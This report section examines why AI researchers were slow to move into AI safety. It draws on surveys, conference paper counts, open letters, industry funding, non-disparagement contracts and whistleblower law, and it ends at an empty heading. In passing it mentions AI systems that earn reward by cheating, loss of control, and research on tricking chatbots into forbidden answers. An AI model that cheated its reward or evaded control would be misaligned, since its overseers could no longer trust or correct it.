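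*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers but did not estimate their share of the field. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers, and the smallest, about undesirable behaviour, included the papers that discussed existential risk directly. The review concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety, and that people can work on it without accepting any theory about extinction. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covers transformative AI, takes nearly the opposite approach. One of its compilers considered papers by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks borderline for inclusion, because people might have done the same work even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI.

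The 70% of AI authors who wanted more safety research were asked about a broad range of work, so their answers are best compared with broad counts of safety research, not with the small literature on scheming or loss of control.

### From the AAAI panel to the first open letter

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, commissioned a panel of AI researchers to study the long-term future of their field. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich, who later criticised Grace's survey. They met at Asilomar in California, following the example of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA.

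In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, and about a large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, discusses the panel alongside what he calls denialism. But the panellists had reviewed the arguments and discussed them with one another, so they seem more likely to have been sincere than afraid to speak. A worried researcher who read the report had good reason to think that most senior colleagues disagreed.

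Five years later the mood had changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides published by the Future of Life Institute, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency and found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He then describes a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributes mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. This is one participant's recollection, but it is good evidence that researchers sincerely changed their minds, because he had chaired the panel and was explaining why people like its members had changed their views. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a new long-running study of AI's effects to the panel's work.

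In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. It published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people eventually signed the letter, including many leading AI researchers. Within days of the letter's publication, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

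The letter and the grants should have helped if researchers had been holding back because they thought they were alone, or because nobody would pay for the work. Stated support did grow. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of researchers in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues thought safety should have a higher priority. Just under half of those Grace surveyed in 2016 had thought so. The difference in wording may explain part of the increase, because the 2019 survey defined safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Only 3% of the 2019 respondents had never heard of AI safety.

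Only 9 of the 2,701 papers in the 2019 conference count were about safety. About two thirds of researchers wanted safety to have higher priority roughly five years before it passed 2% of papers. Pluralistic ignorance and career incentives could each cause such a delay, but researchers may also have wanted somebody to solve these problems and not seen how to start.

The letter was also a weak test of pluralistic ignorance. Few people oppose making AI robust and beneficial, so a signature revealed little about how worried the signatory was. Someone who feared a catastrophe could have read the whole list without learning how many signatories shared that fear.

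### Concrete problems and impact statements

In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda. It described five problems that a machine learning researcher could start on:

- how to stop a system causing damage as a side effect of its task
- how to stop it earning its reward by cheating
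- how to supervise it when checking its work is expensive
- how to let it experiment without doing harm
- how to make it cope with conditions unlike those in its training

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find increasing growth in safety publications since 2016, and assume that the spread of deep learning is part of the cause. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published that year, may have persuaded people who had sincerely thought the subject too vague to work on. It may also have made safety more respectable, since its authors worked at prestigious laboratories. The paper came three months after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, so new evidence about AI's abilities arrived at almost the same time.

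The 2020 NeurIPS conference is a test with fewer complications. The organisers required every author to add a statement about the work's broader impact, including possible harms. Researchers could then read, in nearly 1,900 accepted papers, what their colleagues thought about the consequences of AI. The statements brought no new evidence of danger and no money for safety research, though OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared shortly before the deadline. Safety papers made up 0.7% of all papers at the three conferences in both 2020 and 2021.

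A mandatory statement reveals less than a voluntary one, because readers can't tell concern from compliance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if researchers learned their colleagues' real opinions. It does suggest that asking people to write a paragraph about harm won't change what they work on.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. At the start of May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google, and he began warning about the technology. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, also said publicly that he had changed his mind about the danger. Both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk at the end of the month.

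The share of papers about safety then rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, the largest proportional increase since 2020. NeurIPS closed its 2023 submissions about two weeks before the statement, so the 2024 papers were the first that researchers could have planned after reading it, and the first that most could have planned after using GPT-4. Governments and companies were also setting up new safety teams and institutes during this time.

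These causes are hard to separate even for one person. Hinton and Bengio both said that language models had convinced them that human-level AI could arrive much sooner than they expected, so new capabilities led to their public warnings. Hinton added that he had left Google so he could speak freely, which suggests that his job had constrained him. A doctoral student who switched to safety that summer might have been responding to GPT-4, Hinton's warning or the prospect of a job, and might not know which mattered most.

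In Silva's count, research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, defending and constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Much of this work requires a language model to experiment on, unlike agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents would behave. Agent foundations accounted for about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, although the conferences almost tripled in size. If the warnings had mainly led researchers to express a hidden fear of losing control, agent foundations should have grown as well. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many theorists publish on forums, and newcomers may have shared the fear but preferred problems they could test.

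Many researchers also moved to safety questions because they had moved to language models. Research on large language models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, by the Emerging Technology Observatory's count. Someone who studies how users trick a chatbot into giving forbidden answers may have no view about human extinction. The growth in safety research was not part of a general turn towards social responsibility, though. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts 992 papers on responsible AI, a wider category, at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%, while the number of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS more than tripled.

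Money from dedicated safety funders can't explain most of the growth either. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* compared the papers with a list of safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to at least one of them, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers available for checking were. The search missed some connections, perhaps one in ten, but most of the new work still came from outside the established safety community, from the people whose silence pluralistic ignorance is supposed to explain. Career incentives could still have drawn them in, since a fashionable topic brings publications and job offers no matter who funds the research.

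Researchers interested in safety also became easier to find. According to ICLR's description of a safety meet-up, earlier meet-ups at the three conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew between 150 and 300 people. Someone who had felt alone could see there that others shared their interest, though 300 people is a small share of a major conference's attendance.

By mid-2024, the share of research devoted to safety roughly matched the share of researchers most worried about it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 4.0% of respondents named alignment and control as their main worry about AI, and safety made up 4.2% of that year's papers. The match is partly coincidental, because people don't choose topics by their greatest worry and the two samples differ. But if researchers had avoided a great deal of safety work because they kept quiet about their concerns, one might expect safety's share of papers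 to be well below the share of researchers most worried about alignment and control.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 safety overtook ethics at Silva's ten conferences, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. The growth continued at ICLR and ICML in 2026. By then governments and companies were cooperating more openly on safety. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all among the reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Singapore organised meetings on research priorities in April 2025 and May 2026. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the second meeting was meant to encourage public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI's capabilities.

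The second meeting and the resignations and warnings of that September and October came too late to influence the papers in the 2026 count. The first meeting could have influenced some of them, but so could two more years of progress in AI, more jobs, and the example of colleagues who had already switched.

| Episode | New evidence of AI's abilities | Respected researchers spoke | New money or jobs | Safety papers afterwards |
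|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | Machine perception was starting to work | Yes, mildly | Yes | 0.3% in 2019 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | AlphaGo | Yes | Some | 0.3% in 2019 |
| NeurIPS impact statements, 2020 | GPT-3 | Only as a conference rule | No | 0.7% in 2020 and 2021 |
| Warnings of 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes, strongly | Yes | 4.2% in 2024 |
| 2025 to early 2026 | More capable models and agents | Yes | Yes | 8.3% in 2026 |

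The most useful comparison is between 2015 and 2023. Both years brought new capabilities, public statements signed by prominent people, and new funding, but only 2023 led to a rapid change in what researchers published. The systems of 2023 were far more general than those of 2015, and anyone could experiment on them. This favours the view that researchers were waiting for better evidence or for problems they could work on. It doesn't rule out pluralistic ignorance, because the 2023 statement explicitly mentioned extinction and so revealed much more about what its signatories believed. There was also more money in 2023, and under the threshold models described earlier, a field with a few more people already working on safety may need only a small push to change.

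### Deep learning after 2012

Machine learning has changed direction much faster than this. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a competition in which programs identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within two years almost all the leading entrants were using similar networks, and the approach, known as deep learning, soon spread to speech and language.

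Hinton, Bengio and a few other respected researchers had argued for neural networks for decades, but it took one clear result to persuade most of their colleagues. If the field usually works this way, its slow response to arguments about AI risk needs no special explanation.

Deep learning spread under easier conditions than safety did, so it is a demanding standard for judging safety's uptake. Researchers who adopted deep learning got better results at once, which helped them publish and get jobs, so the evidence and their career incentives both favored it. They could also test it themselves without knowing what their colleagues thought. A researcher who took up safety in 2016 had no comparable way to measure progress, and success might have meant preventing an accident that nobody would ever see.

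### Fairness after 2016

Research on fairness, which tries to stop AI systems discriminating against groups of people, is a closer comparison because it also deals with harm and rarely improves a system's performance. The workshop series that became the field's main conference began in 2014, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), which found 558 fairness articles from a range of conferences and workshops up to June 2021.

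Public scandals seem to have influenced which topics fairness researchers studied. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool American courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. In 2018 news emerged that Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that favoured men. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 1,570 papers and found that interest in criminal justice rose after the COMPAS report and interest in employment rose after the Amazon news. In software engineering, about 93% of the fairness papers covered by *Software Fairness* (2022) date from 2017 or later.

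A rough comparison using Silva's figures suggests that safety research grew more slowly than fairness research, though the lag was years rather than decades. Ethics papers made up 4.6% of the total in 2020, and about 40% of ethics papers concern fairness, so fairness accounted for nearly 2% of papers four years after the COMPAS story, or closer to 1% without the specialised ethics conferences. Safety reached 1.5% in 2023, seven years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

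The answer is different if we count from ChatGPT's release, because safety rose from 1.5% to 4.0% of Silva's papers within two years. Fairness research also grew sharply when language models spread. Among the 692 papers that *Whose fairness?* (2026) analysed, annual output rose from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023, then levelled off at 156 in 2025. Both topics grew at about the same time, so warnings about extinction can't be the only reason researchers became more interested in AI's harms.

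The choice of starting date depends on what evidence should have been enough. In 2016, fairness researchers could measure error rates in data on real defendants, while safety researchers had arguments about future systems and small demonstrations in simulated worlds. People who find those arguments convincing will think the field wasted seven years, and others will think it responded soon after there was something to study.

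Silva objects to the new balance for another reason, arguing that safety research has overshadowed ethics and treats racism as somebody else's problem. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts. Ethics still grew, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Its share of papers held steady overall but fell at the machine learning and language conferences.

The two groups also have little contact. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in their network of authors stayed within either safety or ethics. Researchers who mostly work with their own side could easily misjudge how many on the other side share their concerns.

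If pluralistic ignorance slowed safety research, it most likely did so between about 2016 and 2022, when support was growing but safety still accounted for no more than 1% of papers at the three conferences. The NLP survey, at the end of that period, makes it harder to blame the delay on researchers collectively misjudging how many colleagues feared a catastrophe. Researchers could still have misjudged how many wanted more safety research.

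## Career incentives: funding, jobs, peer review and contracts

Researchers who judge their colleagues' opinions correctly may still keep quiet about AI risk because they have a grant to renew or own shares in an AI company. In the earlier decision rule, F represents what such researchers stand to lose by acting even if every colleague agrees. Almost any change of research direction can set a career back, so career incentives can explain the slow uptake of safety only if F is larger for safety than for other new topics.

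### Who employs researchers and owns the computers

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing share of AI research in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Eastwood reports in *Study*, an MIT summary of the paper, that roughly 70% of people with a PhD in AI now take jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies built 96% of the largest models, and their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. More recent figures cover "notable" models instead of the largest. Industry produced nearly 90% of these in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts industry's share at over 90%.

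University researchers still write most AI papers, even about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks and that cost the most to build. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on these models to senior authors at 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to senior authors at 163 companies. Company rules and share options can therefore directly explain the silence of only a minority of the field.

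The same study also found that academics with more graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, tended to have more success getting papers accepted and cited. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) is more sceptical about the link in NLP. A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for the delay between 2016 and 2022, because much of the safety research of those years consisted of arguments and small simulations, which cost far less than training a leading language model.

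Companies have also become more secretive. Before ChatGPT, they generally let the academics they hired keep publishing, but Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that companies have since published fewer papers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers through US employment records and found that those who moved to industry published less and patented more. Some safety research inside companies may therefore be missing from the conference counts, and outsiders see less of what company researchers consider important.

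### Company money in universities

Companies can also influence academics by paying for their research. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies funded much legitimate science, but steered money away from research on the dangers of smoking and towards research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

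To measure technology companies' reach, the brothers searched the CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from any of fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many professors published too little information to classify, so the true shares with such funding could lie anywhere within a wide range.

| Professors | Total | Funding known | Funded by Big Tech, of those known | Possible share of the total |
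|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 58% | 39–71% |

Including past employment and funding during graduate school raises the share with some financial tie to 84% of all professors whose history was known, and to 32 of the 33 who had written about ethics. That measure includes internships, which are common in computer science, and a summer job fifteen years ago is weak evidence of influence today. The more telling result is that professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company funding than other AI professors. If companies were singling out potential critics to buy their goodwill, one would expect the professors who wrote about ethics to be funded more often.

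Abdalla and Abdalla's paper divided its readers. Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to corrupt anyone. They point out that the tobacco industry's intentions became known only through lawsuits, and that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, are widely thought to have done more good than harm. They acknowledge that four elite universities can't represent all of academia. When other readers told them that peer review would catch any bias, they replied that medicine had peer review too.

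In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Mohamed Abdalla explained how funding could change research without anyone intending it. People who rise high enough in a company to award its grants tend to share its outlook, and they sincerely find proposals that share it more convincing. Academics who need money to get hired or win tenure notice what succeeds and adjust their research questions. This is plausible but hard to test. Studies of tobacco could compare sponsored conferences with independent ones, but Abdalla says every AI conference has technology sponsors.

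The evidence from published papers is mixed on how much researchers' careers depend on company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies fund researchers who already do well. Public and non-profit bodies paid for about half of all papers in those years, so most academics could apply elsewhere for funding.

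Those figures are a lower limit, because authors don't always declare their funding. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that only a handful of papers voluntarily included a conflict-of-interest section. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points to an article on AI policy that did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta.

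None of this shows that company money discourages safety research in particular. Abdalla and Abdalla's main complaint is that companies favour ethics research that treats social problems as technical ones with technical solutions. That preference would hurt a paper arguing that nobody should build a certain system, but help one that makes the system more reliable. Yampolskiy recounts that after a paper described how somebody could deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about its effect on AI funding. This is some direct evidence of pressure against papers of the first kind, but it is a single anecdote from someone who thinks the field is in denial.

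Academics who would like to refuse company money also face a first-mover problem. Abdalla told Williams that many of them care about the issue, but that "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed" because they lose the funding while everyone else keeps it. Learning that most colleagues agreed with them would not solve this. They would need an agreement to act together or another source of money.

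### What papers are rewarded for

A researcher's prospects depend heavily on publishing at leading conferences and being cited. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what successful papers present as their merits. They took 100 of the most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line. Whenever a sentence treated a property of the research as desirable, they recorded that property as a value.

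| What the paper did | Share of 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Valued building on past work | 88% |
| Valued quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Made no mention of any need in society | 68% |
| Discussed possible negative effects | 1% |

One further paper mentioned that negative effects were possible but did not discuss them. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The share of papers with ties to companies, through either funding or authors' jobs, nearly doubled over the decade, reaching 79% among the later papers.

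Birhane and colleagues did not examine rarely cited papers, which may also emphasise performance and neglect harm, so they can't show that emphasising performance increases citations or that discussing harm reduces them. An author who proves a theorem about optimisation may also have nothing useful to say about its dangers. Still, doctoral students learn to write by imitating papers like the ones in the study, and before 2020 they would have learned that researchers weren't expected to discuss harm.

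These rewards disadvantage some kinds of safety research much more than others. A paper on a new way to trick a chatbot, or to prevent such tricks, can report a better success rate than an earlier method, but there is usually no such measure for a paper that tries to define what it would mean for an AI to accept correction. The rapid growth of research on attacks and defences since 2020 fits this pattern, though the spread of language models could also explain it.

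Peer review, like hiring, can mix career incentives with pluralistic ignorance. Reviewers who value safety research may still mark it down because they expect others at the conference to prefer different work, and authors then correctly conclude that safety papers are hard to publish.

### Pay and shares

The gap between academic and company pay has grown much wider. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the difference in 2001. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Few people receive offers like that, but a doctoral student who thinks one is possible has reason to worry about looking hostile to the companies that make them.

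AI companies give researchers much of their pay in shares, which typically become the employee's property over several years. Employees forfeit the rest if they resign early, and their stake in the company's value grows the longer they stay. Public warnings could reduce that value by inviting regulation or frightening customers. Yampolskiy argues that people whose income and reputation depend on AI will find it hard even to believe that it is dangerous. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

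That is a claim about motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions that suit one's interests, and it differs from the simpler claim that people hide their opinions. Someone hiding a worry should admit it in an anonymous survey, but someone who has talked themselves out of it would sincerely give a reassuring answer that career incentives had helped to produce.

### Contracts that penalise speech

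In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

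Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

This is the clearest case of a large F that applied specifically to speaking about an AI company. It also shows how a contract can create pluralistic ignorance. People who signed could not say that they had, so outsiders would have seen employees leave quietly and might have concluded that they had no complaints. However, the terms covered only people who left OpenAI, so they can't explain silence in universities or in the years when OpenAI had few staff.

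A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these mostly cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any law. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

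- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows current and former staff to discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. One would expect this if employees feared for their jobs, but thirteen people can't show how many others shared their concerns.

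Besides contracts, researchers had reason to fear losing their jobs. Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, said the company fired her in December 2020 after a dispute over her research. Google maintained that she had resigned. VentureBeat's *What big tech and big tobacco research funding have in common* reports that Google employees called her departure retaliation and described "unprecedented research censorship". Williams adds that documents leaked that month showed that Google encouraged its researchers to "strike a positive tone" when writing about its technology. Gebru's research concerned discrimination and other present harms, so the risk of speaking out was not limited to people worried about extinction.

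Since then, legislators have begun to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In May 2025, a group of US senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which proposed federal protection for people who report AI security flaws or violations. The European Union's whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

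The California law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't cover interviews with journalists. A researcher who trains models and has a general worry about where AI is heading gains little from it. A confidential report to the state also doesn't let colleagues know that someone shares their worry. These laws may well help regulators discover a specific danger, but they are unlikely to make researchers' private opinions much more visible.

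### Do company researchers worry less?

If company pay and contracts suppress concern, company researchers should express less of it than academics. The UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues recorded where respondents worked, so the two groups can be compared. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much, which fits motivated reasoning, but similar proportions in each sector agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks.

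The question about training data is a better test, because requiring creators' permission to train models on their text and images could cost AI companies a great deal of money. Even so, 43% of industry researchers said companies should need explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics. In the NLP survey, too, a majority of industry researchers agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field. Industry researchers are evidently willing to disagree with their employers when their answers are anonymous.

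Company researchers also differed only slightly from others in what worried them most. They named hype more often (7% against 4%) and jobs a little more often (9% against 7%). None named the environment, compared with 2% of researchers at universities and similar organisations. Motivated reasoning could explain the gap on the environment, since data centres use a great deal of electricity, but not the greater worry about hype, because hype helps companies raise money.

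O'Donovan and colleagues report no difference between the sectors on existential risk or alignment, but their survey could easily have missed one. Only 23% of respondents worked in companies or the public sector, which corresponds to about 850 of the people who answered the question about their greatest worry. With a group that size, a difference of less than about 1.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Only 3.4% of all answers mentioned existential risk, so company researchers could have been a third less likely than academics to name it without the survey detecting the difference.

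A clear difference in opinion between company and university researchers could arise because jobs change people's opinions or because people choose employers that suit the opinions they already hold. Suppose 40 of 100 university researchers think the public worries too much about AI, and a company hires 20 of the 100, including 12 of those 40. Now 60% of the company's researchers hold that opinion, compared with 35% of those left at the university, although nobody has changed their mind. People may also join an AI company because they are frightened of AI and want to make it safer. An average across all companies would then combine some of the field's least worried researchers with some of its most worried.

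A better test would be to survey the same people before and after they changed jobs. If researchers became less worried once they had company shares, and more worried again after selling them, their choice of employer couldn't explain the changes. Participants in the UCL survey answered only once. The results suggest that working for a company has at most a modest effect on what researchers say anonymously, but they don't measure how much company researchers hold back when they can be identified.

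### Safety as a career

Some career incentives now favour work on safety. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. That July the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The AAAI's annual conference introduced a special track for safe and robust AI in 2023 and another for alignment in 2025, so researchers could submit papers to reviewers who had chosen the subject.

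The number of AI safety jobs has grown as funding has increased. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was about 400 altogether. The largest AI companies also employ safety researchers, whose pay and shares can far exceed a professor's salary.

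These sums are still small by industry standards. Meta reportedly offered a single researcher about six times the total of Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. McAleese's 600 technical researchers amount to about 0.4% of the 165,226 people O'Donovan and colleagues identified as having posted AI-related papers between 2020 and early 2024. He mainly counted people at safety organisations, so his figure probably omits many academics who now write safety papers.

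Abdalla's account of how funders shape research applies equally to funders of safety research. Most people who award safety grants believe that advanced AI is dangerous, and they are likely to find applicants more convincing if they share that belief or appear to. A junior researcher seeking one of these grants therefore has a reason to exaggerate a worry about extinction, while one who wants a job building models has a reason to play it down. Someone who wants to work on safety at an AI company may be safest expressing serious concern about AI in general but little about that company.

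The timing of these changes suggests that career incentives influence what researchers work on more than what they believe. AI authors' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change between 2016 and 2023, although safety jobs and grants became much more common, and their support for safety research rose mostly while the field was still small. Safety publications tracked funding more closely, with most of their growth coming after 2023. However, new AI capabilities arrived at the same time as the new jobs and could have drawn researchers to safety even without career incentives.

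## What people inside AI companies say, and what they keep back

In anonymous surveys, company researchers seem about as worried as academics, but most may hide that worry at work. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once.

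The survey came from Movchan Agency, which published the results on its own blog. Companies can use surveys like this to attract attention, and startling figures attract more of it. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, although the headline mentioned only safety, and one meeting was enough for a respondent to count. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, so some may have kept quiet because they thought a product was too weak rather than too dangerous. "AI workers" is also a loose term that could include both people who train the most advanced models and people who sell chatbots, who would have quite different things to keep quiet about.

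The 82% came from a question about penalties, not colleagues' opinions, so it wouldn't measure pluralistic ignorance even if the sample were perfect. When respondents gave their reasons, 42% named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity. In the earlier decision rule, lost equity belongs to F, the penalty that remains even if every colleague agrees. Blacklisting could also belong to F, since a worker might expect it because executives punish criticism, but a worker might instead expect it because other people in the industry would disapprove, which depends on how many of them share the concern.

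To tell whether respondents' fear of blacklisting came from misreading the industry, Movchan could have asked them to guess their colleagues' answers. For instance, 72% said they would personally support a pause on AI capability. If they had guessed that only 30% of their colleagues would, the fear might well come from a misreading. If they had guessed 70%, it would look more like an accurate view of what employers punish.

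### The July letter

By the time of that survey, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had publicly warned of a real risk that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter they released on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The total had passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

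A letter like this can correct pluralistic ignorance by showing employees how many others will publicly support a concern. Some signatories had this in mind, including John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. In another 2026 letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused the government of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". But they were partly unsure whether a rival company would give in, which is different from misjudging what its staff privately think.

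The July letter surprised some close observers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, became more optimistic about humanity's choices, largely because of the letter. Both had followed these companies for years. If they underestimated the support, employees with less interest in the subject may have done so too. But they may have been surprised by how many people would sign publicly, rather than by how many were privately worried.

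The signatories were a small minority of staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The DeepMind share is probably a little too high, because at least one Google signatory worked in another part of the company. All three shares are poor estimates of concern. Trask counted the signatures on the day the letter came out, the staff totals include people in sales and recruitment, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior employees. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind safety researcher, wrote that he was glad this was "consensus across labs". He may be right, but only 4% of employees had signed the letter, which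 isn't enough to establish a consensus.

Nearly a quarter of the people on the list, 267 of 1,134, withheld their names. That proportion is smaller than in the Right to Warn letter of 2024, but it is still notable because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed this statement. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers.

The wording was also mild and didn't mention extinction. Mowshowitz thinks it was deliberately ambiguous so that people could sign whether they feared a catastrophe or merely wanted to be prepared. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, objected that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security incidents when a signatory meant the end of humanity. The letter therefore showed employees that many colleagues wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many thought AI might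 kill everyone.

### Coxon's resignation

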